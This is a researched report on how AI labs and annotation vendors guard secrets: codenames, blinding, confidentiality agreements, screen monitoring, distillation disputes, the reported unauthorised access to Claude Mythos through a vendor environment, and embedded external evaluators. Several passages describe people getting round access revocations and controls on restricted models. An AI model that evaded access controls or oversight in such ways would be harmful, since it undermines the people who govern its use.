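- OpenAI's agreement for businesses, in its version of May 2025, has a similar ban with an exception. Customers may use output to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models.
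- Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers may not support anyone else's attempt to do so either.
- Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid people to use Claude to develop competing products, including to develop or train AI models, or to help another person do so.

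Read literally, "develop" and "build" could cover a comparison that a lab uses to decide what to fix, and none of these clauses exempts evaluation. OpenAI does make an exception for classifiers, so a lab might argue that it may train a scoring model on ChatGPT's output, because the model never leaves the company and only sorts answers into better and worse. But if the lab then used that model to train a competing chatbot, OpenAI could reply that its output had helped to develop a competitor. The agreement doesn't settle this, and it is too recent to have governed Bulba.

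In practice, both Anthropic and OpenAI accept comparisons. News broke on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of GPT-5's release. OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that evaluating other companies' systems is "industry standard" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic didn't dispute this and said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse writes that OpenAI would keep such access, while The Decoder writes that Anthropic did not make this clear.

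Anthropic's policy thus tolerates something that its written terms could be read to forbid, and the company can decide case by case whom to tolerate. Commercial rivalry affects those decisions. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Google was in a safer position because it is a major investor in Anthropic. It would not tell TechCrunch whether it had permission to test Gemini against Claude, so Anthropic may have expressly approved the comparisons or simply not objected to them.

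### Training directly on Claude's answers

A lab can copy a rival's abilities faster through distillation than by paying raters. It sends the rival's model many prompts and trains its own model on the replies. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises a 2026 report in The Information, describes xAI doing this for months to improve its coding models. After Anthropic revoked xAI's official access to Claude in January 2026, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, a coding assistant that also gave them access to Claude.

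*How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* (Kay, 2026), the original report, relies on six unnamed people involved with the work, who describe a long "cat-and-mouse game" between the two companies. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) treats their account as an allegation. The account is consistent with Elon Musk's admission in court, under oath, that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, a practice he called standard in the industry.

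If the report is right, the personal accounts broke Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid any use of Claude to train AI models. Whether Blackbox AI also broke its terms depends on its contract with Anthropic and on what it knew, because the commercial terms only forbid a customer from supporting someone else's attempt.

The WebDev Arena project and the distillation both broadly aimed to make Grok match or beat Claude at programming. The raters could tell xAI which of two web pages people preferred, but each judgement took a person's time. A script can collect more answers from Claude in an afternoon than the 1,729 rewrites in the Bulba spreadsheet, and each answer includes working code to imitate. Distillation also needs no raters, who might recognise Claude's name on a screen and tell a reporter, but it leaves a record of the prompts with Anthropic or whichever company resold the access.

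## What workers are told and how labs separate tasks

Vendors differ in how much they tell raters. Mercor's raters often learn neither the client's name nor what the work is for, but many raters on Google projects know they are working for Google, even when there are two other companies between them and Google. Labs and vendors also limit what raters can learn by using blinding, divided teams, confidentiality agreements and software that records the rater's computer. Most of these measures have other uses, such as fairer ratings or cheaper labour, so a lab that adopts one isn't necessarily trying to protect a secret.

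### What raters know about their work

Dzieza's interviews, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), show how little a Mercor worker may find out even over several projects. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and a supervisor later said it was cancelled. Her second project involved conversations that seemed to come from Malaysia and Vietnam. The third looked almost exactly like the first, except that she also had to make the model fail and earned $8 an hour less. It may have come from the same client as the first, or from another lab that wanted the same thing.

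Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to minute-long conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped. In many of them, a person was talking to a chatbot and now and then murmured agreement. Ernest guessed that the client wanted an AI that could hold a natural conversation, but he didn't know, and the timings would also help a company that transcribes meetings.

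The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The two groups first tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it through social media and workers' networks. Union members and people with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole.

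Several of the workers named Google as the client, including some whom the staffing firm Digitive supplied to GlobalLogic, which in turn supplied Google. They complained about the rules and the purpose of the work. One GlobalLogic worker's tasks changed without warning after she had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone, and she now does something different every day. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear.

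Some of these workers drew conclusions about the client's plans anyway. A Digitive worker in Texas had rated tasks about rating AI tasks, and took this to mean that companies want to pay as few people as possible. The tasks also suggest that Google was building or testing a model that grades answers. This is algorithmic information, but it is not very surprising because labs have published research on such graders for years.

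Few academic studies from 2025 and 2026 ask workers directly about secrecy. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) comes closest. It combines a questionnaire and desk research with data that workers obtained from companies by using their legal right to see it. The use of such requests suggests that workers could not find out who was supplying whom just by asking. But in October 2026 a European privacy group accused Scale AI of leaving such requests unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

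### Codenames, blinding and divided teams

A codename hides the client from raters and from anyone who hears them talk or reads a job advertisement. It fails when the material gives the client away, as when the rating platform showed Google's raters the name Claude beside an answer that identified the model as Claude. A codename also lets ten raters who each know one thing about Raven find each other on a public forum and combine what they know, which they couldn't do if the project had no name. Raters' nicknames may keep the vendor from noticing, but a competitor could quickly connect Poe with Raven.

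Labs often also withhold the names of their vendors. Silva, who writes for the research group SOMO, reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Without a vendor's name, a rival doesn't know whose raters to approach. But Silva found at least 30 companies that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia by searching press reports, union statements and the companies' own publications. A competitor could do the same in a few weeks.

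Anthropic's descriptions of its raters have become less useful to a competitor. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Anthropic said it had recruited the most prolific of the highly qualified American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and later added people from the freelance site Upwork. For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic described the kinds of tasks and wrote that "several data work platforms" engaged and managed the workers.

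Labs would want blinding even if they had no secrets, because raters who know which answer is the client's may favour it or mark it down. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for Telus, told the union's researchers that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows him the results side by side. He knows the client and the product, so blinding can protect only information about how the versions differ. If one version kept putting forum posts near the top, Gill could see that Google was experimenting with forum posts, but he couldn't tell whether Google meant to show more or fewer of them unless he knew which version was newer.

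Vendors also divide a job so that each group of workers sees only one stage. An aspiring screenwriter told Dzieza he had recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while he clattered pots and pans in his kitchen. Another time, he gave financial advice over the phone to a series of people he assumed were other workers. Recordings like these may then go to someone like Ernest, who doesn't know why they were made, while the screenwriter doesn't know how they will be labeled.

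This protects a job's method better than its purpose. A client that pays a man to clatter pans at a chatbot probably wants its voice model to understand people in noisy rooms. But neither worker could say how many hours of noisy speech the client had bought, how it mixed them with clean speech or what it did with Ernest's timings. A rival would need to know all three to copy the training. The managers who pass files between teams can see more of this than either worker.

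Separate chat systems limit what workers can learn from one another. Mercor gives the teams that play invented companies their own email accounts, calendars and chat application. This is mainly to produce realistic office data, but it also keeps much of the team's conversation on systems Mercor controls. Ordinary projects are more open, with hundreds of people in one Slack channel. A lab with its own raters also has to separate them from its engineers. If both groups use the same chat system and email domain, a rater may be able to look up the engineers' names and teams or open a channel that somebody forgot to restrict. If the two groups use separate systems, a rater has to rely on what colleagues choose to pass on.

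### Several vendors, or none

Silva counted 18 data-work companies that apparently supply Amazon, and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. These figures cover all kinds of data work and come from public sources, so they show only roughly how widely a company spreads its chatbot projects. Silva's explanation is that a client with many vendors doesn't depend on any one of them and can shop around for the best deal. The union's report offers a similar explanation for GlobalLogic's use of at least seven subcontractors, which may have to underbid one another.

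Whatever the motive, splitting work among vendors means that no vendor sees everything the lab orders, but it also creates more places where something can leak. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year, a lab with one vendor has a 5% chance of exposing everything it has outsourced. A lab that spreads the same work evenly over 15 vendors that fail independently has a 54% chance of at least one leak, but each leak exposes only a fifteenth of the work, so the average amount exposed is the same.

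Spreading the work therefore protects the lab only if a fifteenth of the material is worth less to a rival than a fifteenth of the value of the whole. That is probably true of training methods, which make little sense in fragments. It is less likely to be true of priorities, because a rival can learn from a single project's instructions that Google wants a better voice assistant. And if several vendors rely on the same faulty software, one thief may get into all of their systems.

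Switching suppliers also increases the number of people who have seen a lab's instructions. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, which got about 30% of its revenue from Google, and said that new suppliers would do the work on its AI model. The new suppliers' raters then had to learn what Google wanted, and Appen's raters, who still remembered it, needed other work.

A lab that hires raters directly avoids revealing its priorities to a vendor that may also work for its rivals. But the raters then know whose model they are working on, as Khan did at xAI. Documents can also still leak. Journalists obtained the guide xAI gave its own tutors on how to recognise "woke ideology".

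Labs could also forbid raters from working for competitors. A salaried tutor might accept this, but it is a lot to ask of people who often have no tasks. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when they had none. More than half had another job, though not necessarily in AI. An exclusivity rule would also weaken a vendor's case that its raters are independent contractors. Scale AI argued to Silva that they are, pointing out that contributors choose when and how much they work. In California, where most of the large American labs are based, courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor after they leave. Labs and vendors can still require former raters to keep what they saw confidential.

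### Confidentiality agreements and Scale AI's suit against Mercor

Confidentiality agreements are standard in the annotation business. Silva reports that Amazon checks the cybersecurity of the annotation vendors it recommends to its cloud customers, and whether the vendors' employees sign such agreements.

The main weakness of confidentiality agreements is that breaches are hard to detect. A rater who describes a project to a friend at another lab leaves no record. The person doing the work may also not be the person who signed. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, and one advertisement it examined showed a dashboard from Scale AI's Outlier. Someone who buys an account can read the project instructions without having agreed to keep them secret.

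People who take the agreements seriously may say less than they need to. A Digitive worker told the union's researchers that the agreements hurt people's CVs by preventing them from describing their work in detail. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports a more serious case. A worker who reviewed graphic material every day believed her agreement prevented her from explaining this to her psychotherapist. She told the therapist she worked for a call centre, and the counselling didn't help. No lab would have lost a competitive advantage if she had said that she looked at violent images.

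American law gives labs and vendors a reason to insist on confidentiality agreements even if they never sue a rater. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. If a lab let thousands of raters talk freely and a competitor obtained its instructions, the lab might be unable to claim them as a trade secret.

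Scale AI sued Mercor under trade-secret law in September 2025, in federal court in San Francisco. It also sued Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, who had joined Mercor the month before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale alleges that Ling copied more than 100 documents, many of them about customer strategy, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, and that he met Mercor's chief executive, Foody, while still at Scale. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, retelling a TechCrunch report, adds that Scale accused Ling of trying to introduce Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers before he resigned. The complaint withholds this customer's name and uses only "Client A".

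Mercor denied wanting Scale's secrets. According to Briefly's *Bay Area AI companies embroiled in trade secrets fight*, Mercor co-founder Surya Midha said Ling had mentioned some old documents in a personal Google Drive and that Mercor had never opened them. Ling replied that Scale had asked him not to do anything with the files and that he was still waiting for guidance. Law360's page on *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) lists the filing but no later ruling or settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

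If the allegations are true, the measures that keep raters ignorant would have made no difference, because Ling managed relations with customers and had to know who they were and what they wanted. Scale's lawyers called the documents a roadmap for competing unfairly with Scale, which suggests they contained information about customers rather than about how to train a model. Another lab might still have found some of it useful, since a vendor's plan for winning a customer is likely to describe what the customer is trying to build.

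It is easier for a company to sue over documents a worker took than over what the worker remembers. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in the same federal district, dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time. xAI had accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. Lin found that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). By that reasoning, a lab that hires a rival's former rater and asks about the job hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, although the rater may break a confidentiality agreement by answering.

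### Software that records the rater's screen

Mercor made Katya agree to install monitoring software called Insightful before she could start. It times raters' work to the second and tracks what they do on their computers. If a rater doesn't type for a few minutes, it displays a prompt asking whether they have been working, and Mercor may deduct the time it counts as unproductive. The company told Dzieza that it needs such software to record hours accurately and to stop raters from using AI. Raters who know the software is running will also hesitate to copy a project guide, although it can't detect a phone pointed at the screen.

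Time pressure led some raters to switch off Insightful. Chris, a television writer, turned it off while reading his instructions so that he would appear to finish faster, which meant he read the most informative part of the task unobserved. A retail specialist had to make models fail within a time limit that fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off, pasted her prompt into ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer. If the client was a competitor of OpenAI, she had given OpenAI a prompt that the competitor was using to find weaknesses in its own model, though OpenAI would probably not have recognised it among other users' prompts.

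Monitoring also creates a second copy of whatever the rater sees. Scale AI's Outlier platform appears to monitor workers in especially close detail. In October 2026, noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* announced five complaints against Scale AI under European data-protection law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked on the complaints, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session.

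Noyb's concern is the workers' privacy, but if such a video shows the text on the page, it also contains the prompt, the answers and any guide that the rater opened. Noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic as customers of Scale, so one archive of sessions could hold several labs' tasks. The complaints also allege tracking by third parties, and each company that received such a file would be another place to steal it from. Scale rejected the allegations the next day. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale said it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, and that no regulator has found that Scale broke the law.

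Workers allege that thieves have already reached such an archive at Mercor. The company faced at least seven class actions by late April 2026 after its data breach, Bindley (2026) reports in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. In *Mercor Data Breach*, an account of its own suit, the law firm Hausfeld lists what Mercor allegedly kept in one place: recorded interviews, face scans, background checks, tax and bank details, and screenshots that Insightful took on workers' own devices.

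The plaintiffs want compensation for the exposure of their personal information and have little reason to point out what the screenshots show about the labs. But a screenshot taken while a rater reads a project guide is a copy of a page of that guide. If Insightful took one screenshot every ten minutes from the 5,000 people in Mercor's Slack workspace for Meta, and each worked 20 hours a week, it would collect 600,000 screenshots a week. Many would show the same few pages, and a thief would have to sort through them. Still, codenames and divided teams would offer little protection against someone who could view all the teams' screenshots together.

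Plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of sharing data from the monitoring with its clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. If it did, the sharing may have been harmless where the data showed only a lab's own tasks, which the lab already knows. But if a rater worked for two labs on the same computer, a screenshot taken for one might show the other's task, and Mercor could unintentionally pass on a rival's secret.

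Some companies don't use this software. In 2024, workers at Accenture who write for Google's help service negotiated a contract that prohibits keystroke and mouse monitoring. They aren't raters, and Google's help pages are public, so a lab might not accept the same terms for work on an unreleased model.

### The reasons for secrecy and its costs

The labs' most obvious reason for secrecy is to keep rivals from getting free access to findings the labs paid for. Secrecy also protects other people. Project Lily's raters read real conversations, and without a duty of confidentiality, a rater could repeat a stranger's question about a pregnancy or a debt. Red-teamers collect prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and if these leaked before the lab fixed the problem, people could use them to misuse the model.

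Some secrecy helps prevent cheating, as with the checks for AI use. A rater who knows which answers are tests can take care over those and rush the rest. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told the union's researchers that the platform explains little about suspensions because it wants to stop scammers. She objected that honest workers then lose their livelihood without learning why. Both points are fair, but a platform could tell suspended workers which rule it thinks they broke without revealing its detection methods.

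Hiding the client's name may also prevent sabotage by someone who dislikes a particular company. It probably wouldn't have stopped the contractor who deliberately picked bad answers, since that contractor told Cox they felt guilty about this kind of work in general.

But raters may judge answers less well if they don't know who the answers are for. Suppose that in Katya's second project a user in Hanoi writes three sentences with five mistakes. One answer corrects all five, and the other responds to what the user said and corrects only the worst. The first may be better if the client is building a language tutor, and the second if it is building a general chatbot. If half the raters guess one purpose and half the other, the two answers will get about equal ratings, even though all the raters would agree if they knew the purpose. The client could prevent this by including a sentence about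 its users, without giving its name.

The union's survey contains many complaints about missing context. 46% of respondents said that several times a week or more they had to do tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all bad work. Haste and cost are likelier causes of most of these problems than secrecy, because many of these workers knew that they were working for Google, and Google would have revealed little more by training them properly.

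Secrecy does more damage to informed consent. One worker told the researchers she had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were for. An Outlier worker opposed military and police uses of AI but assumed the work would be used for them. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Outlier workers describe collecting strangers' personal data, although the platform had advertised expert work. A vendor could tell people before they start that a project has a military use or involves personal data. That would reveal something about the client's plans, but much less than naming the client would.

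Labs give away even less when they warn raters about disturbing material, since a competitor learns almost nothing from a notice that a task contains violence. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), researchers worked on the design of such warnings with crowd workers and 15 task creators, 11 of them from industry. Most vendors in the union's survey seem to accept such warnings, since 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. But 11% said they would lose their job if they refused, so their signatures are weak evidence of consent.

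Vendors can be more open when the client doesn't need secrecy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a preference dataset that Nvidia released publicly. The paper names the two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, and says that all annotators agreed, through the vendors, to the use of their data for training models. Nvidia intended to release the data, so it had much less to lose by explaining the work than a lab with an unreleased model would.

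Raters may also see a model do something harmful and be unsure whether they can tell anyone. A rater for Cynet, another of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, described an answer that said ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The rater called this completely false. But in 2013 the American Academy of Neurology judged that ginkgo probably helps and recommended considering it, though the answer may well have overstated the evidence. A lab could reasonably cite such a case as a reason for raters to report problems internally first, where someone can check them.

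American law allows raters to go further in some circumstances. People, including contractors, are immune from trade-secret claims if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. But bad medical advice from a chatbot may not break any law, and the immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist. A rater who is worried about an unreleased model may therefore have nobody to tell except a manager at the vendor, who has an interest in keeping the client. Silva cites press reports that GlobalLogic dismissed workers on Google's Gemini in 2025 after they had raised concerns about pay and conditions. A colleague who wanted to report a dangerous model would have reason to expect the same treatment.

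## Outside access to unreleased models

Most raters can read an unreleased model's answers but can't send it their own prompts. In the invented task about the bakery's two leases, the rater sees that answer B made up a clause. A rater who could prompt the model might change the rent, remove one lease or ask again in Portuguese, and would soon know whether the model often invents clauses or did so only once. A competitor would want that access far more than a set of answers to other people's prompts. It could test the model on tasks its own customers care about and collect thousands of answers to train on, as xAI reportedly did with Claude.

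Some raters write their own prompts. The linguist who tried to stump models with obscure theories chose his own questions, but he worked in one field, his prompts passed through the vendor, and he had to write a rubric for each prompt that stumped them. He learned a good deal about how the models handled linguistics and very little about anything else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could test and secure their own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of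 the announcement and then used it regularly. The forum's members gather news of unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's access with naming details from the breach at Mercor to find the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The investigation was still open, and it wasn't clear which vendor was involved, when Jungco (2026) wrote about the case on 22 April in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

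The public evidence comes from very few people. Gizmodo notes that Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source who claimed to belong to the group and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that somebody outside the programme could use Mythos, but much weaker evidence of what the group did with it. The source said that members had stayed away from cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to avoid detection, but a group that had attacked someone would be unlikely to have shown Bloomberg the results.

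The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If true, this would matter more to competitors than the access to Mythos did. Anthropic had already announced Mythos, and Fortune had reported its existence earlier, after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own models, had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos. An unannounced model could have revealed what Anthropic planned to release next. But SiliconANGLE mentions the screenshots and the demonstration only in connection with Mythos, so the source's word seems to be the only evidence of access to other models.

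Some security specialists thought a leak was almost certain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, interviewed David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could use the model. Even a small risk per person adds up at that scale. If 5,000 people had access and each independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63%. But the outsiders reportedly got in through a contractor that evaluates models, so a shorter list of partners would not have stopped them. Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could get into Mythos, China must already have done so, but there was no direct evidence of this.

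### How far the case applies to raters

The reports don't specify what work the contractor's employee did. "Evaluating" a model could mean professional security testing, which requires live access, or choosing between two answers. In a side-by-side comparison, the lab may have generated both answers days earlier and sent the vendor only the text. The rater's login then opens a web form that isn't connected to the model. If raters talk to the model, the vendor's platform has to be connected to it, and a stolen or shared login is more useful to an outsider.

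The case shows that codenames and divided information can fail when someone combines details from different sources. The login reportedly came from one company and the naming details from another, and neither might have been enough alone. A lab that assesses each vendor separately could easily miss this risk, because the second vendor's security does not affect what the first has already lost.

Nobody can calculate from one case how often contractors let outsiders in. The Mythos case became public because a member of the group talked to a reporter. A rival lab or an intelligence service would have kept quiet, so there may be other cases that aren't publicly known. However, Mythos was an unusually tempting target. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect challenged people to break in. Few people would go to the same trouble for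 a test version of a more ordinary model.

Even successful intruders would have learned little about how Anthropic trains its models. They could send prompts to Mythos and read its replies, but nothing in the reports suggests that they saw its training data, the criteria Anthropic used to reward it or its numerical weights. They mainly gained strategic information, which was much better than what a rater gets because they could test any ability they were curious about.

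### Test versions under invented names

Labs sometimes let the public try an unreleased model without identifying it. On Chatbot Arena, LMArena's site for general conversation, visitors compare two models, either of which may be a test version that a lab has submitted under an invented name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

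The paper objects that a few large labs could test many versions and withdraw the scores they disliked. This can inflate a result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good and that chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would on average be about 20 points above the version's true level. LMArena replied that any lab may submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to one lab when another chooses to test more. That answers the charge of favouritism if every lab knew about the option and had the resources to use it, but it doesn't remove the inflation.

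A visitor to the site can ask anything without signing a confidentiality agreement, but can't choose which model answers. If the site showed 100 models equally often, two per comparison, a particular test version would appear in 2% of comparisons. A visitor would need about 50 prompts on average to see it once, and a competitor would need about 10,000 to collect 200 of its answers. The visitor sees only an invented name, though people try to recognise a model's maker by its style. Someone who correctly attributed one of the 27 versions to Meta still wouldn't know whether Meta was going to release that version or drop it. They could be surest that Meta was preparing a release, which is useful to a competitor for perhaps a few weeks.

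In return for this exposure, labs get prompts and votes from many people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, even limited extra data improved results on ArenaHard, a test made up of similar prompts, by as much as a relative 112%. A gain of that size would raise a model's win rate from 20% to about 42%. A lab could reasonably accept strangers seeing a few answers from a model it plans to release soon anyway.

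LMArena has to know which lab submitted each version, so it learns much more than its visitors do. Like an annotation vendor with several clients, it can see how many versions each lab is testing and how well each one does, long before the public can.

### Experts who test models under contract

Labs also hire outsiders to find out what an unreleased model can do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), independent organisations received early versions of GPT-5, and some could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The specialists then scored how much its advice would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

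Like raters, these specialists judge answers and fill in a form. But they also write the scenarios, know whose model they are testing, and see how it behaves without the safeguards that the public version will have. A competitor could learn from one of them how capable the underlying model is at biology, which is hard to discover from a public chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject.

Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, an unreleased model and everything it writes are confidential, and a tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the tester's proposed publication date, so a tester who finds a flaw in March may be freer to describe it in June if the model has been released by then, although OpenAI still reviews the text. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality also ends after two years, except for trade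 secrets.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that this is too late, because a model can already do damage while the lab is using it internally. It wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees, which would expose far more of a lab's secrets than any rating task does. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to a version of this arrangement in autumn 2026.

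### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave company equipment, desks and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their access to the tools was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to read this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

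OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the rules for Anthropic's evaluators.

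| Evaluators | What they can see | What limits their reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can redact information in preset categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
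| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only, with their raw chains of thought | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

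Critics think OpenAI's evaluators will see too little. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Even the narrowest of these arrangements lets an outsider read internal tests that no rater is known to have seen.

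The first results from Anthropic suggest which secrets a lab guards most closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions, although any competitor would want to know them. But it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

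A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, and on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic has an interest in defining sensitive information broadly, and outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary. But the company apparently cared more about hiding the details behind its rate of progress than the rate itself. Those details may also be hard to use, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

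METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A rater who reached an equally unwelcome conclusion would have no right to publish it or to say that the client had removed the evidence.

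Evaluators with this much access are also attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. With staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, METR will know confidential information about two direct competitors, as a large annotation vendor does. Most raters work at home on their own computers, but Anthropic supplies its METR team with company equipment, and OpenAI provides devices for Transluce's staff on its premises. The labs can therefore keep much of the material these evaluators use on machines they control.

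## Experiments on recognising a model from its text

Blinding protects a lab only if the answers don't reveal which model wrote them. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether they do since 2025, mostly with computer programs and occasionally with people. Programs can usually recognise a well-known model from a single answer. Recognising an unreleased model is harder because nobody outside the lab has samples of its writing for comparison.

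### Programs that name the model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups, on 10,000 answers from each model. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With only two models to choose between, its accuracy was at least 97% for every pair.

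To find out what gave the models away, they removed or scrambled parts of the answers and trained the classifier again:

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| The whole answer | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
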